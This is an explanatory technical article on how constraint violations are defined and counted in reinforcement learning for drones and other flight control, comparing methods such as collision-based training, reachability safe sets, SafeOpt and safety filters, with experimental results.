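# Constraint violations in reinforcement learning for flight: during training and after deployment

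## What counts as a violation, and when it is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to control something by trial and error. Researchers have used it to fly small drones, racing quadrotors, a fighter and a passenger-class jet. The program works in short time steps, perhaps a hundred a second. At each step it receives the state of the aircraft (altitude, speed, attitude, rate of turn) and chooses an action, such as a thrust for each rotor or a deflection for each control surface. It then receives a reward, a number that the designers have tied to the task. For example, the program might earn ten points for passing a gate and lose one for drifting off course. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. The program learns by adjusting the network's parameters to increase the return,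 which is the total reward over a flight.

An untrained network issues more or less random commands. The learning algorithm tries variations and makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. This works only if the program sometimes takes actions that currently look poor, which is called exploration. Common exploration methods, such as occasionally picking a random action or treating every untried action as if it were good, don't account for danger. A robot helicopter using them may well fly into the ground, an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of how learning systems can cause accidents. Many standard algorithms also discard old experience after each update, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) observe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these algorithms have to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

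A constraint violation is a moment when the aircraft breaks a stated limit, such as a minimum altitude, a maximum bank angle or a required clearance from obstacles. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) separate recoverable violations, such as exceeding a speed limit, from unrecoverable ones, such as a crash. They recommend ending the simulation at a crash, because otherwise the program has to learn what to do after crashing as well as how to fly.

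A training violation happens while the policy is still learning, in a simulator or in the air, whereas a deployment violation happens while the finished policy is in its intended use. A low number for one does not imply a low number for the other, and it is easy to quote the wrong one.

### Limits on the average and limits on every flight

The usual way to write a limit into the learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of the loop above, in which the next state depends, perhaps with some randomness, only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second number at each step, a cost c, typically 1 when the aircraft is outside its limit and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

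maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J_R(π) its expected return, d a budget that the designer sets, and

J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

the expected discounted cost. E stands for an average over many flights, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later steps less weight, which is mathematically convenient and a little odd for safety. With γ = 0.99, a dip below the minimum altitude at step 500 weighs less than a hundredth of the same dip at take-off. Ray and colleagues left discounting out of their cost.

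Designers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, without setting a constraint. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release that accompanied the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a small simulated drone that had to dodge moving obstacles. When a standard algorithm trained the drone with fixed penalties, the drone gave up safety for higher return, and larger penalties made the training unstable.

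An acceptable collision rate is still a rate, though, and a minimum altitude does not usually work that way. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways to state a safety limit. Three of them matter most for flight:

- an expected constraint, J_C(π) ≤ d, which single flights may exceed;
- a probabilistic constraint, P(the aircraft leaves its limits at any step of the flight) ≤ δ;
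- a hard constraint, under which the cost must stay below a threshold at every step, with probability 1.

Suppose two policies each make flights of 1,000 steps. One spends a single step below the minimum altitude in every flight. The other stays above it in 99 flights out of 100 but spends 100 steps below it in the remaining one. Both average one unsafe step per flight, so a constraint on expected cost cannot distinguish them. The chance of a violation in a given flight is 100% for the first and 1% for the second, yet most people would prefer the first. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to average cost because it treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode (one attempt at the task, here one flight). In their illustration, two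 paths have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe run is eight steps on one and three on the other.

An average can still bound a probability, as Wachi and colleagues explain, because the chance of any violation is never larger than the expected number of violating steps. The bound is useful only when the budget is tiny. To guarantee that at most one flight in a hundred has a violation, the designer has to hold the average to 0.01 violating steps per flight. A budget of 25 steps only bounds the probability at 25, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Mestres and colleagues used the inequality to impose a probabilistic limit on their drone. Training on that limit directly tended to stall, possibly because a sparse signal slows learning, so they trained on a cumulative cost shaped so that meeting the budget also limits the probability.

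Averages can also mislead because they are taken over many flights, while an operator may own only one aircraft. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better because it earns about 89 points per trip on average, against 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 trips, and it is almost certain to be destroyed eventually.

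Hard constraints avoid these problems, but their guarantee of "probability 1" applies only to a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. A gust stronger than any in the model can still break the limit.

### Four separate counts

J_C(π) ≤ d is a condition on one policy, and training produces a long series of policies, one after each update. The common methods for expected constraints typically guarantee that the policy meets its budget only in the limit, as Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, point out, with a possibly unbounded number of violations on the way. A report of "few violations" could therefore refer to any of four things:

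1. violations in a simulator during training, which damage nothing;
2. violations in the air during training, which can destroy the aircraft;
3. violations of the final policy in simulation, where the simulator's physics decides the outcome;
4. violations of the final policy in flight.

Mestres and colleagues cover the four counts unevenly. They trained their drone entirely in simulation and plot the first count in detail, as the share of training episodes with at least one violation, over five repetitions. Their method kept that share low throughout. The second count does not apply because the drone never learned in the air. The end of the training curve gives a fair idea of the third. For the fourth, they report in one sentence of the main text that the real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, but they don't give the number of flights. They also prove that, if the first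 policy is safe, the constraint value of every successive policy in training stays within a bounded margin of the limit with high probability. But that value is an average over episodes, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

For violations during training, Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate:

ρ_c = (sum of all costs during training) / (total number of steps during training).

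They allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, a cost rate of 0.025. Their simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run could include 250,000 unsafe steps and still count as satisfying its constraint. This is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in a real aircraft.

A final score leaves out the unsafe steps taken during training, because it measures only the trained policy. In the benchmark's 18 simulated environments, one constrained algorithm (PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty for violations as it learns) finished with 2.6% of the excess cost of its unconstrained counterpart. Its cost rate over all of training was 24.5% of the counterpart's, which means it took roughly a quarter as many unsafe steps. The two percentages are not quite comparable, since the cost rate also includes steps that the budget permits.

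The cost rate has its own limitations, which Ray and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging over a long run can hide early harm. If a learner crashes 1,000 times in its first million steps and then flies without violations for nine million more, its cost rate falls to a tenth of what it was after the first million, although all 1,000 crashes still happened. A learner that swings between very safe and very unsafe policies can also have the same rate as one that is moderately unsafe throughout. Eckel and colleagues address the first problem by scoring each third of training separately.

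The counts can differ widely. Suppose three learners each control a drone that must stay at least two metres above the ground, and each flight lasts ten seconds, or 1,000 steps.

Learner A trains in a simulator and crashes in 4,000 of its 20,000 flights, with nearly all the crashes early in training. Learner B trains in real flight with a safety filter, a monitor that replaces unsafe commands, and never breaks the limit. The experimenters then switch the filter off and fly the aircraft over a net. Learner C trains in a simulator and is allowed an average of five steps per flight below two metres. Its final policy averages four. Out of 1,000 flights, 990 never drop below two metres, and the other ten each spend 400 steps, or four seconds, below that height.

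| Learner | Training, simulator | Training, air | Final policy, simulator | Final policy, air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 of 20,000 flights | none flown | 0 of 300 | not yet flown |
| B | none flown | 0 of 500 | not tested | 0 of 100 with the filter, 40 of 100 without |
| C | not recorded | none flown | 10 of 1,000 | not yet flown |

For a drone that has to fly without a filter, A is probably the better choice, provided the simulator is close enough to real flight, even though B ranks far ahead on training violations. B's zero counts are results of the policy and the filter together, which is why Hamilton and colleagues tested each finished policy 100 times in environments with and without the filter. Whether C passes depends on the form of the limit. It meets its expected constraint comfortably, would meet a 2% probabilistic constraint on this evidence, and breaks a hard constraint.

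### Why some knowledge has to come first

B's clean training record depended on people who already knew which commands would crash a drone. No algorithm can guarantee safe exploration of a real aircraft without some knowledge of this kind. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most earlier work assumes ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Their counterexample is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

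An aircraft cannot recover from some states, such as a crash. Suppose that one of the actions the program has not yet tried leads to a crash, and that it has no information about which. Its experience with other actions helps only if it assumes some connection between them, for instance that a helicopter at eleven metres responds much as it does at ten. Without such an assumption, the program can find out what an action does only by taking it. It could stay safe by refusing every untried action, but then it would stop learning.

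Moldovan and Abbeel use a prior belief about the dynamics in which uncertainty about one state is correlated with uncertainty about others. The program can then learn about a state before visiting it, which they consider critical for safety. They compare this to a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter, who spins up the blades until it barely lifts, puts it back down, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely by cutting the power.

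Under this definition, a policy is δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the helicopter, a return policy exists that brings it back with probability at least δ, given the belief about the dynamics. The same return policy must be used for all dynamics that are possible under that belief. Going out is therefore unsafe if there is certainly a way back but it could be either of two routes and nothing indicates which.

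A safe explorer must avoid dangerous states and also be able to return from the states it visits. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated Mars rover without the second requirement soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. With both requirements, the rover explored the safe ground around a crater and did not attempt to drive in. Ray and colleagues think reversibility is a poor general definition of safety because it forbids good irreversible actions, such as dropping a rescue package, along with bad ones. Their objection is fair, but it does little to weaken the case for prior knowledge, because a crash is irreversible and bad on any definition.

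*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a theorem about programs guaranteed to eventually become optimal in any environment. Such a program has to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event either happens or becomes impossible for it to bring about. The program's own destruction is one such event, so the program ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. Aircraft designers can avoid the theorem by requiring only a policy that flies one aircraft in ordinary air, but limiting the problem this way already relies on prior knowledge.

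In practice, the amount of prior knowledge required can be small. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of choosing between buying a tiger and buying a book about tigers, where it takes little knowledge to tell which is safer. For a robot helicopter, the designers might add a rule that spins up the propellers to gain height whenever it is too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They can also confine learning to conditions where mistakes are survivable, such as by flying a quadcopter high enough for a person or another controller to rescue it. A simulator provides much more prior knowledge. It moves violations from the second count to the first, to the extent that its physics is right.

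### How much a run of clean flights proves

Suppose a finished policy violates its limit in a fraction p of flights, and that the flights are independent. The chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest violation rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If no violation occurs in n independent trials, the violation rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. A higher rate would produce n trials without a violation less than 5% of the time. The delivery robot example uses the same calculation, starting from a known risk. A 1% risk per trip leaves a 5% chance of surviving 300 trips, and 3/300 is 1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is roughly 4.6/n.

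Thirty clean flights, a good number for a research project, are therefore compatible with a violation rate of one in ten. Learner A's 300 clean flights are compatible with a rate of one in a hundred, and that limit applies only in the simulator. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean flights, and aviation authorities require far lower rates for catastrophic failures. A simulator can run that many flights, but even a million simulated flights would not show how far the simulator differs from real flight.

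The rule also assumes that flights are independent and have the same p, and real test programmes do not fully meet either assumption. Thirty flights on one calm afternoon, with one airframe on one route, provide less evidence than thirty independent flights. A frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change, is at least the same controller on every flight. With online learning, the policy keeps changing as it learns from flight data, so the thirtieth flight tests a different controller from the first, and there may be no single p to bound.

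## Small drones that learned in the air, with thousands of collisions or with none

Most researchers who let a program learn on a real aircraft design their experiments to avoid violations. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, instead deliberately crashed a cheap hobby drone about 11,500 times and used the recordings to teach a neural network to avoid obstacles. Around the same time, other groups had quadrotors learn in the air without collisions, either by computing beforehand which states were safe or by starting from a safe controller and changing it in small steps.

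### Learning from 11,500 collisions

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 with a camera, an accelerometer and a protective hull. It took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. Then it returned to its starting point and picked another direction, repeating this until it couldn't recover from a collision. Gandhi and colleagues ran this procedure in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flight, with a collision every 12 or 13 seconds on average. They did not steer the drone into obstacles by hand, because human intuition would have biased the choice of obstacle. Recordings of human pilots would have been even less useful for training a network, because people avoid collisions when they can, so the recordings wouldn't show the last second before one.

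The accelerometer recorded the moment of each impact, so the images could be labelled automatically. The team labelled the first images of each flight, taken far from the obstacle, "carry on" and the last images before the impact "don't go straight", and discarded those in between. They then trained a standard image-recognition network to tell the two kinds apart. In use, the network rates the whole camera image and its left and right parts. If the way ahead looks clear enough, the drone moves forward and turns towards the side with the better rating. Otherwise it stops and turns on the spot until the view ahead is clear. The team collected data in two rounds and used the network from the first round to fly the drone in the second, so that the later collisions came from situations the network had got wrong.

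This is supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) on data from exploration, not full reinforcement learning. The second round resembles trial and error, but there was no reward to maximise, and Gandhi and colleagues wrote the steering rule themselves. They thought deep reinforcement learning would need too much data, on the order of a million examples.

They tested the network in six environments against three baselines: a straight line in the best available direction, a network that estimates depth from a single image, and people who flew by joystick and saw only the drone's camera image. Each method flew five times per environment, and a flight ended when the drone hit something or began circling on the spot. The table gives the average distance in metres.

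| Environment | Straight line | Depth estimate | Collision-trained network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (also used in training) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (also used in training) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Narrow hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Narrow hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
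| Corridors with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The network flew two to nine times as far as the depth method. The gap was widest at the glass doors, where depth estimates tend to miss the glass. People did better than the network in four of the six environments. Five flights per environment is a small sample, but the network's advantage over the depth method is large and appears in all six.

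After 11,500 violations in training, the finished policy still failed every few minutes at best. Its average flight lasted from 47 seconds in the corridors with turns to three and a half minutes in the empty hallway. That was a good result for a hobby drone with one camera, but the policy would be useless for an aircraft that must never collide.

The collisions were affordable because the hulls were cheap and easy to replace, and Gandhi and colleagues put the cost of even a catastrophic failure at next to nothing. The method has no safety guarantee and relies on crashes being cheap. If one collision in a hundred had wrecked the aircraft, collecting the same dataset would have destroyed 115 aircraft.

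*Collision Replay* (2021) later used the same kind of data to train a network to predict how far away a collision is, rather than only whether it is within some number of steps (the near/far label). The network was also slightly better at predicting near or far than one trained on those labels. On a score where 1 is perfect, it reached 0.86 against 0.85 for collisions within two steps, and 0.66 against 0.62 for collisions within eight.

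### A safe set and an override

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, had a quadrotor learn to fly close to the floor without hitting it. An on-board controller kept it steady sideways, so the learner controlled only vertical motion, and the state x had just two parts, altitude and vertical speed. The limits were the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The model of the aircraft was

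vertical acceleration = k_T u + k_0 − 9.8 + d(x),

where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and k_T and k_0 are constants that the team measured on the ground with a scale. The last term, d(x), is the disturbance. It stands for every force that the rest of the model leaves out.

A quadrotor can be between the floor and the ceiling and still be unsafe. If it is half a metre up and falling at 3 m/s, it hasn't broken its limit yet, but it may be unable to stop in time. Suppose full thrust gives a net upward acceleration of 6 m/s². Stopping then takes 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75 metres. If unmodelled forces might reduce that acceleration by up to 1.5 m/s², the designer can count on only 4.5 m/s², and stopping may take 1 metre. If they might reduce it by up to 3 m/s², stopping may take 1.5 metres.

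The safe set contains every combination of altitude and speed from which some commands can keep the aircraft within its limits indefinitely, despite any disturbance in the assumed range. It is the largest control-invariant set within those limits, meaning that some command can always keep the aircraft in the set. Assuming a wider range of disturbances gives a smaller safe set, which leaves fewer states in which to learn.

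Fisac and colleagues computed the set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game. One player chooses the thrust and tries to stay away from the limits. The other chooses the disturbance, within its range, and tries to push the aircraft out. V(x) is the smallest margin the aircraft will ever have if it starts at x and both sides play perfectly. Where V(x) is negative, the disturbance can force a violation. The override follows directly:

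- if V(x) > 0, use the learner's command;
- otherwise, use the command that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance.

Close to the floor, the scheme overrides the learner with full thrust. Inside the safe set the learner may do anything, so the scheme works with any learning algorithm. But the computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables.

For the hardest test of the override, the team set all the learner's parameters to zero and started it in mid-air. It first commanded zero thrust, and the quadrotor fell until it reached the edge of the safe set, where the override applied full thrust and levelled it off just above the floor. The learner used a policy-gradient method, which uses recent rewards to adjust the controller's parameters in the direction estimated to increase reward. At first it made little progress, partly because the override kept interrupting,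 which left little data on the effects of the learner's own commands. After about 40 seconds it began to climb towards its target. By 60 seconds it was roughly following a target that alternated between 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres, and the override stepped in only on the steep descents. The learner and the override together kept the quadrotor from crashing throughout the test.

In that flight the assumed disturbance range was a fixed guess of ±1.5 m/s². To replace the guess with measurements, the program compares the acceleration it measures with the one the model predicts, and treats the difference as a sample of d. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to scattered data and also estimates its own error, turns these samples into a mean d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state. The new range is the 95% interval

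d̄(x) − 1.96 σ(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ d̄(x) + 1.96 σ(x),

and the program recomputes the safe set from it, which took about two seconds.

The Gaussian process's first estimate, from ten seconds of flight data, gave too narrow a range for the disturbance and therefore too large a safe set. A further check prevented an accident. Between recomputations, the program updates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the assumed range, and it triggers the override when that probability falls too low. The override took over several times and kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a model from 20 seconds of data gave a better set.

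The fan experiment tested the same check in airflow that the model did not include. A lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path. The assumed range was ±2 m/s², and this time the program did not recompute the safe set. After about 45 seconds the team turned on a fan that stood on the floor, aimed at the quadrotor's side and slightly upwards. The on-board controllers had to work harder to hold the quadrotor in place, which produced a vertical force missing from the model and strongest near the floor. With the check running, the override took over and kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, and did so again the next time its path took it low.

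Both flights had the same safe set and the same override at its edge. The guarantee assumes that the real disturbance stays within a given range. The fan pushed the disturbance outside that range, so the edge of the set was in the wrong place. The guarantee still holds, though, if the range is right along just one contour of V between the aircraft and the edge, because the override stops the aircraft from crossing that contour toward the edge.

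The check works only if the aircraft detects the discrepancy while it still has room to retreat. The fan made this easier because its effect built up gradually as the aircraft descended. A sudden gust at 0.1 metres might leave no time to react. Fisac and colleagues describe the version they flew as a best-effort measure with only a local guarantee. They show one flight with the check and one without.

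### SafeOpt: trying new settings next to safe ones

A safe set requires a model of the aircraft. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, did not use one. They used the same type of drone that Gandhi and colleagues crashed, and tuned its position controller, a very small policy, by trial and error. They adjusted two parameters, called gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to the drone's distance from its target and to the drone's speed. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways with one pair of gains, a, and the program scored its performance as J(a).

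The method is a modified version of SafeOpt, an algorithm for optimising an unknown function without trying unsafe inputs. A Gaussian process again supplies a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, this time for the score of every pair of gains, including pairs that nobody has flown. From these the algorithm forms a lower and an upper bound,

l(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a) and u(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a),

with β = 2 in the experiments. A pair counts as safe if its lower bound l(a) is at least J_min, the lowest acceptable score. Suppose J_min is 0. A pair with a predicted score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 has a lower bound of 1, so the drone may try it. A pair with a predicted score of 8 and a standard deviation of 5 has a lower bound of −2 and has to wait, even though it will probably turn out better.

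The algorithm considers safe pairs that might be the best of all or might enlarge the safe region. A pair a might enlarge the region if a trial as good as u(a) would qualify at least one new pair as safe. The algorithm then flies whichever of these pairs has the widest gap between its bounds, because that trial is the most informative.

Berkenkamp and colleagues gave the algorithm 10,000 pairs to choose from and deliberately included some that were certain to crash the drone. The algorithm started from a stable but poor controller and ran 30 trials, or 150 seconds of scored flight. No trial fell below the threshold, and the final controller was faster and smoother than the first. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of model without the safety rule, would have begun with a pair that makes the drone unstable.

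The guarantee holds only if the starting gains are safe, since unsafe gains would violate the constraint on the first trial. This condition is usually easy to meet because most aircraft have a working controller before tuning begins.

It also needs a known limit on how abruptly the score can change, which is harder. The original SafeOpt used a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the gains. Suppose a pair of gains scores 10, the threshold is 0 and L is 100. Every pair within a distance of 0.1 must then be safe. If the true constant is 200, the score could reach zero at a distance of 0.05, and the algorithm will treat pairs between 0.05 and 0.1 away as safe even though they may crash the drone. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the constant because it is one more number to tune, and relied instead on the smoothness settings of the Gaussian process,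 which make the same assumption in another form. They acknowledge that cautious settings make a violation less likely but require more trials.

Smoothness is also most doubtful at the border between flying and crashing, where it matters most. A crashed trial often yields no usable score. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, one simple remedy is to give every crash a fixed penalty, but keeping the function smooth at the border can then take considerable expertise.

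Even with a safe start and a smooth function, β = 2 is a rule of thumb. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of this family of algorithms replaced the value required by the theory with such a heuristic, which voids the formal guarantee. In their numerical experiments, the true function went outside the heuristic bounds even in fairly benign cases. The rigorous value depends on a particular measure of the unknown function's complexity that they know of no way to bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Their own algorithm returns to using a Lipschitz constant, along with a limit on measurement noise, because engineers can sometimes obtain these from physics or a good simulator. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind this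 work, concludes that SafeOpt and its relatives produce "cautious" behaviour in practice but do not ensure hard constraints.

This seems a fair description of the quadrotor result. Thirty trials without a violation are weak evidence, since by the rule of three the true violation rate could still be as high as about 10%. The gains also changed from trial to trial, so the trials did not all test the same controller. The constraint applied to a score for the whole five seconds. Unstable controllers usually score badly, so the threshold probably excludes them, but a drone that swung too close to a wall and then settled well might still pass.

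### Learning on real drones in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments retrain a whole neural network within seconds or minutes of flight. They can do this because most of the trial and error takes place in a simulator that runs alongside the real aircraft.

Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, first train a policy for about 15 seconds on a very simple model of a quadrotor. Once the quadrotor is in the air, three processes run in parallel on a workstation. One flies the current policy and records what happens. Another trains a network to predict the difference between the measured and the modelled acceleration, much as Fisac and colleagues did with a Gaussian process. The third adds this correction to the simulator and improves the policy there, with an update every five seconds. The simulator is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in the policy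 would alter the reward without trying many variations.

In simulation, under a constant push of 2 m/s² along each axis, adaptation cut the average hovering error from 1.23 metres to about 0.11. On hardware, Pan and colleagues fixed a stand under a 190-gram quadrotor, bringing it to 260 grams, and aimed a fan at it. The policy compensated after two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds of flight, whereas Fisac's quadrotor had kept away from its fan. But Pan and colleagues' method has no safe set or override, so nothing protects the aircraft until the policy has adapted. The only crashes they report occurred in simulation, with a competing controller under disturbances beyond its training range. They give no crash count for the real flights.

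Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, use a similar loop to make a quadrotor fly faster. The path is fixed, and a number α sets how long the quadrotor takes to fly it. The program adjusts α to minimise

λ_speed α + λ_safe Σₖ Ψ(Eₖ − E_th),

where Eₖ is the predicted distance from the path at step k, in a measure that also counts errors in attitude, E_th is a threshold, and the two λs are weights. The function Ψ is close to zero while the error is well below the threshold and climbs steadily above it. While the quadrotor tracks its path well, the program shortens the time. When the error approaches the threshold, it gives the quadrotor more time. In about 100 seconds of flight, the top speed on a back-and-forth course rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s. When the team added a 60-gram payload or clipped the propellers, the tracking error jumped and then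 fell sharply after one update.

Ren and colleagues describe the threshold as a safety constraint, but it works as a penalty. The program weighs it against speed and, by design, settles close to the threshold. As they acknowledge, the model that makes the prediction learns only from stable flight, so it is least reliable near the quadrotor's limits, which is where the method takes it. Their paths included no obstacle avoidance, and a motion-capture system supplied the quadrotor's position. In simulation the error stayed below a threshold of 0.35 metres. They report stable tracking in the real flights, but not the number of flights or crashes. Gandhi and colleagues, working on a different task, needed 40 hours but counted every collision.

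Other groups have reduced exploration in the air even further. In a demonstration in *Crazyflow* (2026), a paper on a fast drone simulator, someone throws a drone into the air, and a computer trains a policy from the drone's predicted state. The policy reaches the drone in under half a second, in time to steady it before it hits the ground. *REFLEX* (2026) again uses deliberate collisions, with a 371-gram drone surrounded by a flexible ring. The team recorded the drone's motion from 30 to 300 milliseconds after real impacts and started 70% of the simulated training episodes from those states. The real collisions supplied only these starting points, and the policy learned to return to a level hover in the simulator.

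*Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a learning algorithm that adjusts the settings of a conventional controller 500 times a second. It runs on the drone's own small processor, which has 192 kilobytes of memory. The tests included changing wind and a heavy payload, and compared the algorithm with settings that experts had tuned by hand over several days.

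The closest successor to the fan experiment comes from Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*. Their program also learns the disturbance from flight data and adjusts the safety limits to match, but uses a form of reachability analysis fast enough to run in real time. They flew a real drone through a canyon while unknown outside forces pushed on it, and report that the learner had more freedom than under earlier methods with no loss of safety. The safety guarantee still depends on the learned model correctly predicting the disturbance in the air the drone is about to enter.

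## Training behind a safety filter, then taking it away

When Fisac's quadrotor learned to fly close to the floor, a safety filter replaced the commands that would have made it crash. Aerospace papers call this kind of filter run time assurance. Safety filters make learning on a real aircraft much less dangerous because they can prevent most or all training violations. But if a designer later removes the filter, perhaps to save computing time on a small drone, the policy has to fly without its corrections for the first time.

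### How a safety filter works

A filter works with two sets of states. The admissible set contains every state in which the aircraft meets its limits. The control-invariant set inside it contains only the states from which the aircraft can keep meeting them. Fisac and colleagues computed this second set for their quadrotor.

For a drone that only moves vertically, a simple formula describes the control-invariant set. Let z be the height above the minimum altitude and v the speed of descent. With a net upward acceleration of 6 m/s² at full thrust, the drone needs v²/12 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of

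m = z − v²/12.

While it descends, it can still avoid a violation as long as the margin m ≥ 0. At a height of 1.25 metres and a descent speed of 3 m/s, m is 0.5 metres.

At each time step the policy proposes a command, and the filter checks it before it reaches the motors. Hamilton and colleagues describe two ways for the filter to intervene. One, the simplex filter, predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to. It passes the command unchanged if that state is in the control-invariant set, and otherwise switches to a backup controller, which is usually worse at the task but reliably safe. For this drone, the backup could be full thrust. With half a metre of margin almost any command passes, since even zero thrust for a hundredth of a second uses up only about eight centimetres.

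An active set-invariance filter corrects the command instead of replacing it. At every step it solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints to respect:

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to dm/dt ≥ −αm,

where u_π is the policy's command, u is the command that goes to the motors, and α is a positive constant. The constraint allows the margin to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it gets there. If u is the drone's net upward acceleration, then dm/dt = −v(1 − u/6). In the state above, with α = 3 per second, the constraint works out to u ≥ 3 m/s². A command of 4 passes unchanged, and a command of 1 becomes 3. This filter therefore steps in earlier than the simplex filter, but more gently.

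Both examples are explicit filters, which rely on a formula for the control-invariant set. For most aircraft, it is hard to write such a formula without ruling out many safe states. An implicit filter instead simulates the backup controller from the predicted state, and accepts the policy's command only if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits. This is easier to set up but takes more computing. Both kinds of filter need an aircraft model, and the accuracy of that model limits how well they protect the aircraft.

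### 880 policies with the filter on and off

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method. The three tasks were keeping a pendulum upright, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. All three were simulated, and none involved an aircraft.

In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target. It had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The main safety limit was a maximum speed that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. A policy could therefore obey the limit and still arrive slightly too fast to dock.

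The study compared four filters (simplex and active set-invariance, each in an explicit and an implicit version) and five training methods:

- no filter and no penalty;
- no filter, with a penalty for each violation;
- a filter and no penalty;
- a filter, with a penalty for each intervention;
- a filter, with the training data recording the filter's command in place of the policy's own.

It also compared two standard algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and SAC (soft actor-critic). PPO learns only from recent experience with its current policy, while SAC also reuses older experience and favours trying a variety of actions. SAC rarely managed to dock under any training method, so its docking results are of little use for judging dependence on a filter.

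The table gives results for PPO with the implicit simplex filter. Each row averages the results of ten policies, each tested 100 times. The last column compares the average number of steps above a speed limit with the average length of an attempt.

| Task | Training method | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps over a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Filter, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 of 176 |
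| 2D docking | Filter, interventions penalised | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 of 415 |
| 2D docking | No filter, violations penalised | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 of 697 |
| 3D docking | Filter, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 of 215 |
| 3D docking | Filter, interventions penalised | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 of 704 |
| 3D docking | No filter, violations penalised | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1 of 741 |

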